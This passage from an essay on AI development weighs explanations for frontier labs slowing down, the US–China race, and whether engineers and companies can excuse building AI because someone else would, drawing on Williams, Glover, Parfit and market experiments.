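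Berkowitz suggests that the companies endorsed pacing because it may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. In September, members of Congress were demanding action on AI, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. This pressure may explain the timing of the endorsements, but Berkowitz's explanation fits Amodei's November proposals less well. Amodei asked for binding federal rules, said that states should be free to set stricter ones, and wanted companies to remain liable even if they obeyed the rules.

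Some critics think Anthropic wants those rules in order to keep competitors out. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that rules written for companies with many lawyers would let the incumbents "close the club". Yet a rule that applies only to frontier companies burdens Anthropic before it burdens a start-up. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, also replies that industries usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas people are arguing about AI in public. Critics have better evidence in a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress before it leaked in October. One of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including the part about whether federal rules would override state laws.

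| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Anthropic extends the delay in January because it missed a safety target, and outside evaluators confirm this | It starts training on time with the security work unfinished |
| Saving money | Companies cut total spending on chips and training | They spend as much as before, but on safety research |
| Limiting competition | Private messages about each other's schedules, followed by higher prices | One company keeps slowing down after its rivals speed up |
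| Avoiding regulation | Companies lobby against binding rules and speed up when Congress loses interest | They support rules that cost them money and obey them early |

Outside evaluators could supply much of this evidence if companies let them publish their findings. The lawsuit could also produce some, because a judge can order the companies to hand over internal messages if the case goes far enough.

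### What about China?

Even if every American company slowed down, Chinese companies might not. Sacks and others argue that a slowdown would let China catch up, and Amodei partly agrees. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In November he said American models were usually six to twelve months ahead.

A lead of 6 to 12 months limits what Amodei's plan can achieve. If American companies halve their speed and Chinese companies keep to theirs, a 6-month lead disappears in 12 months and a 12-month lead in 24. By then, the slowdown has delayed American AI by 6 to 12 months. Slowing more gently uses up the lead more slowly but doesn't increase the total delay. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for safety research, so his plan also needs a longer lead or a Chinese slowdown. He wants to keep American controls on chip exports to China, which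 could lengthen the lead.

The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American research and products, they will also slow down when there is less to copy, and American companies could gain more time than their lead suggests.

Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will require many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead could provide. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. The pause would use the American lead as time to bargain, but a government that suspects a trick could use that time to catch up.

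Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue that racing isn't in either country's interest. They think a race would make nuclear conflict and other catastrophes more likely and leave safety researchers too little time, and they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser completely. If they are right, the two countries are playing something like the trust game, in which each would prefer to be cautious if it expected the other to be. But governments act on what they believe the payoffs are. A president who thinks that "whoever wins AI wins" will conclude that going fast is always the better choice, even if he is mistaken.

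Chinese suspicion is another obstacle. Amodei's plan proposed both cooperating with China and restricting its access to chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the state newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Chinese leaders have little reason to slow down under a plan whose supporters expect it to preserve an American lead.

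The two governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Either side could use it to warn the other about an escaped system. To slow down together, they would also need a way to check what is happening in each other's data centres, which a hotline doesn't provide.

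## If AI will be built anyway, is it wrong to build it?

Until a law or an agreement binds every AI company, an engineer who joins one can say that the work would go on without her. Economists call this the *replacement excuse*, the claim that an act is permissible because someone else would otherwise have done it. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) gives the examples of Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016, who both argued that if Britain stopped its defence industry from selling arms, someone else would supply them.

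For AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. People will build advanced AI whether or not I help.
2. So my help makes no difference to what happens.
3. An act that makes no difference to what happens is not wrong.
4. So it is not wrong for me to help.

Even if AI is certain to arrive, a company can affect when it arrives, how safe it is and who controls it. If a company makes a dangerous system arrive six months sooner, the people working on safeguards have six months less to prepare. But if a careful company builds a system that a reckless one would otherwise have built, fewer people may get hurt.

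The excuse that someone else would build it anyway also depends on how likely that is. Suppose a project would cause $10 billion of harm, and there is a 90 per cent chance that someone else would carry it out if I refused. Refusing would still prevent $1 billion of harm on average, which is a strong reason to refuse.

Replacements are also seldom equally good. Employers usually offer a job to the candidate they expect to do best, so if that person refuses, they have to turn to someone they rate lower. The difference may be tiny in routine work, but it could be large in frontier research if, as Drago argues, very few people can advance the most capable models.

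### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers discussed similar reasoning, which they called the idle argument. In the version Cicero reports in *On Fate*, fate has decided whether you will recover from an illness or die of it. The outcome will be the same whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected this conclusion. He argued that two events can be fated together, so that you recover *because* you call the doctor. In one of his examples, Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, but it would be absurd to add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman".

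In the same way, the forecast that people will build advanced AI does not mean they will build it whatever anyone does. It may be true only because thousands of engineers will keep going to work. If so, those engineers can't collectively cite it as proof that their work doesn't matter. But a single engineer can still say that her colleagues would finish the job without her, and Chrysippus's answer doesn't address that excuse.

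Drago calls the belief in a fixed technological future "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. He objects that this belief excuses people for speeding up harmful technology. That is a fair criticism of anyone who regrets what they are building, but it applies less to Barnett and colleagues, who think full automation would be good and so don't need an excuse for pursuing it.

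### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams invented the best-known test case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, but he is in poor health and can't find work. His wife's job is hard on their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

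A *consequentialist*, who judges acts by their results, will probably tell George to take the job. His family gets an income, and the weapons arrive more slowly than if the keen rival took it.

But a careful consequentialist would count more results than these. Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* considers a similar scientist, who could look for more useful research instead. If he refuses on principle, he may make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he must deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

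Glover accepts that these side effects aren't always decisive. They matter much less if the scientist has no influence, a large family and almost no chance of other work, which is close to George's situation.

A follower of Immanuel Kant would ask whether George could want everyone to act on his principle, which is to do harmful work whenever someone else would otherwise do it. If everyone followed that principle, each person could justify making the weapons by pointing to the others, so the weapons would always get made. No potential victim could want that. Kant also held that we must never treat people merely as means. If developing the weapons treats their future victims that way, it is wrong for George to do it even though his rival is willing to.

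Glover doubts that asking "what if everyone did that?" can settle the question. He cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the answer depends on how fully we describe the act. The thought of every chemist working on weapons is alarming. But if we ask only about chemists whom someone equally able would replace if they refused, it makes no difference whether they all do the work. A Kantian can reply that the test concerns which principles people could accept, not the total harm that results.

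Williams himself appealed to *integrity*. He thought that each of us is more responsible for what we do than for what other people do. George has built his life partly around his opposition to chemical weapons. If he must give up that opposition whenever a rival's plans change the calculation, other people's aims determine his actions and his own convictions count for very little.

Glover answered Williams by discussing Williams's companion case, in which Jim, a visitor to a South American town, can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth. If he refuses, soldiers will shoot all twenty. Glover would admire a man who couldn't bring himself to shoot, though he would think the man made the wrong choice. But a man who refused in order to protect his integrity would be letting nineteen other people die to keep his own hands clean.

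This objection is weaker against George. His refusal doesn't condemn anyone to certain death, and if he accepts, the only benefit is that some research may go more slowly. An AI engineer is usually closer to George's position than to Jim's.

AI also differs from chemical weapons because it has many peaceful uses. An engineer who believes that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, and that the people at risk have been treated fairly, doesn't need the excuse that someone else would build it anyway. That excuse matters to engineers who think the work would be wrong if nobody else were willing to do it.

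### Harms that many people cause together

Glover also discusses people who think their own contribution is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No single bandit noticeably harms any villager this time, but the villagers still lose their whole lunch.

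Glover concludes that when a hundred acts, each with an effect too small to notice, together cause a noticeable harm, each person is responsible for a hundredth of it. If a thousand engineers together bring a dangerous system forward by a year, each accounts for about nine hours. Nobody would notice a nine-hour difference, but the engineers can't treat their shares as zero, because together they add up to a year.

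This reasoning doesn't refute the replacement excuse, because an equally good replacement would have contributed the same nine hours. Derek Parfit offers a better reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If acts that make no difference are never wrong, neither of them did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

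Five AI companies could be in the same position as the two killers. Each says, correctly, that the other four would build a dangerous system even if it stopped. But if all five stopped, nobody would build it, so the companies can't excuse themselves by citing what the others would do.

Parfit's reply is weaker if a sixth company is waiting to take over, because then the five could not have prevented the harm even by acting together. It therefore applies best to an industry where few companies are able to build the technology, which is true of frontier AI for now. Parfit can explain why the five did wrong together, but his reply doesn't settle what one company should do if it has tried and failed to persuade the others and knows they will continue.

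An act that makes no difference to the outcome may also be wrong because it is unfair. If four companies slow down and the fifth keeps racing, the fifth benefits from the safety the others create by slowing down. Glover thinks such free riding is unfair only when it burdens others, as when one man stops helping to push a car uphill and leaves more work for the rest. *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes from Pomona College, objects that he assumes only effects on other people matter, whereas unfairness may be bad even if it burdens nobody.

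### Should careful people build it first?

Some founders of AI companies have a stronger argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI later that year. Anthropic has similarly argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier.

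The founders can't combine this with the replacement excuse. The excuse depends on their making no difference, but they claim to make a large and beneficial one. For that claim to be true, three conditions must hold:

- Other companies would build similar systems at about the same time.
- The new company behaves more safely than those companies, even when caution is expensive.
- Its arrival doesn't speed up the race so much that the extra danger cancels the benefit.

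An invented example shows how these conditions interact. Without the new company, the first powerful AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The new company would cut that risk to 10 per cent if it finished first, and it has a one-in-four chance of doing so. But its arrival makes its rivals hurry, which raises their risk to 22 per cent. The overall chance of disaster is then a quarter of 10 plus three-quarters of 22, or 19 per cent, so the company has slightly reduced the risk. If the rivals' risk rises to 24 per cent instead, the overall chance is 20.5 per cent, and the company has increased the risk.

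But every competitor can say the same. If four founders each believe that their company is half as likely as any other to cause a disaster, at most one of them is right. A founder who has no better evidence than her rivals should therefore put her chance of being right at one in four at most. If she is wrong, her company carries the same 22 per cent risk as the others. Allowing for that raises the overall chance of disaster in the first version of the example from 19 per cent to about 21 per cent, which is higher than if she had stayed out.

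The history of the industry supports this objection. Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI as an alternative to Google, some of its employees later left to start Anthropic, and Musk went on to found xAI. Each new company gave the existing ones another competitor, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding competitors usually makes a disaster more likely.

Founders can defend building AI by pointing to how their companies behave. Anthropic kept its first Claude model off the market in 2022 and restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, both at a commercial cost. But it also dropped its pledge to pause, and Dario Amodei admits that a leading company's progress speeds up the other companies. Anthropic may have sped up AI progress only a little while it was small, and much more after its models began to overtake OpenAI's. So an argument that justified founding the company in 2021 may not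 justify training its next model.

The example also leaves out benefits and alternatives. A careful company might persuade its rivals to adopt better safeguards, which would lower their risk. But its founders could also have spent their time on safety research or lobbying for a law, so entering the race must be better than those options, not just better than doing nothing.

### How people use the excuse

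Experiments can test whether people behave worse when they have the excuse that someone else would do the same thing anyway, though not whether the excuse is a good one. In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech reported that markets made people more willing to let a mouse die. The mice were left over from other research and laboratories would have killed them anyway, but the experimenters bought and cared for every mouse that a participant spared.

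In one version of the experiment, each participant chose once between taking €10 and saving a mouse's life, and 46 per cent took the money. In another, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. Over ten rounds, 72 per cent of the sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In the University of Bonn's press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk suggested that people in markets with many traders excuse themselves by saying "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will."

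In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) noticed that Falk and Szech had compared a single decision with ten rounds of bargaining. They ran an experiment in Zurich to separate the effect of the market from that of repetition. Participants could share 20 Swiss francs with another person, or let the experimenters donate 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. The table gives the percentage who were willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less.

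| | Deciding alone | Bargaining in a market |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Ten rounds | 69.4% | 74.5% |

The market made almost no difference when participants played the same number of rounds. The figures were much higher for ten rounds than for one, partly because the ten-round figures use each person's lowest price in any round. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, the figures fell to about 57 per cent in both settings, still well above those for one round. The researchers suggest that people who behave well in one round may feel entitled to behave badly in another.

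Neither experiment properly tested the replacement excuse, because a participant who refused to deal could save the mouse or the donation. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) tested it directly by studying choices that someone else could make if the participant declined. A 2017 version of the paper reports that people did not use the excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish choice, but became more selfish when there was no such norm. The published version concludes only that a clear norm can limit the effect.

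Ziegler and colleagues found that a norm may not stop people from doing something they consider inappropriate if others would do it anyway. They set up markets with five buyers and five sellers, in which each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. When each person could trade only one unit, 16 per cent tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing. When any trader could serve the whole market, so that one person's refusal would not stop a trade, 83 per cent did. Participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in both markets.

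Further tests suggest the excuse caused most of this change. The result was the same when everyone in the market knew that the others had average moral views, so a few ruthless traders can't explain it. People also traded more when the experimenters led them to believe that more others were trading. In an earlier version of the study, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020) also found that people left these markets with too low an opinion of the other traders' morals. If AI executives make the same mistake, they will underestimate how many of their rivals would prefer to slow down.

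Mentioning the excuse can affect people's choices. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) gave 2,414 Germans choices such as a cheap flight from Munich to Paris or a more expensive train that emits much less carbon dioxide. Some read that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take the seat. According to preliminary results, this made people more likely to choose the polluting option, especially for travel and clothing. Danzer and Holzmann point out that the excuse ignores the long run, since airlines and shops will supply less if enough customers stay away.

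People who can't prevent a harm alone have a good reason to want a law that binds everyone. But Holzmann (2026) found that when other consumers could replace anyone who held back, support for a carbon price fell by five percentage points if the money went into the general state budget. Support did not fall with either of two other plans for spending the money.

All these experiments involve small sums and ordinary participants, not executives deciding whether to release an AI model. They make it plausible that the excuse influences such decisions, but we can't tell from them how much.

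### Does pressure excuse a director?

Suppose a director votes to release a model she considers dangerous, because shareholders would otherwise replace her with someone who would release it. Their threat explains her vote, but that doesn't settle whether the vote was justified or whether she is less to blame for it.

The threat would justify her vote only if giving in led to a better result than refusing. It might, if she kept her seat and used it to win stronger safeguards. But she would have to say which safeguards she expected to win and by when. Otherwise, she could use the same reasoning to approve every release.

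Employee pressure can affect the results more directly. The OpenAI staff's threat to move to Microsoft in 2023 was a real argument for reinstating Altman, whatever their motives, because the work would have continued without the directors. Directors have much less reason to yield to an employee revolt if the work would stop or slow down a lot after the staff left.

Pressure may reduce the blame for giving in, even if giving in was wrong. Courts in England and the United States generally accept duress as a defence to a crime only when someone has threatened death or serious injury. Moral judgement can be more lenient, but the size of the threat still matters. A director who might lose her seat and part of a fortune has a weak excuse, especially as the law would usually protect her if she chose caution. A junior engineer who would lose his only income, and perhaps his right to stay in the country,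 has a much better excuse.

Directors are also partly responsible for the pressure to grow if they signed contracts that their company can pay for only by growing quickly. And they are harder to replace than they may claim. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work to OpenAI within hours, but a director who resigns and publicly explains why she thinks a model is dangerous gives regulators, customers and staff information that her successor would probably have withheld.
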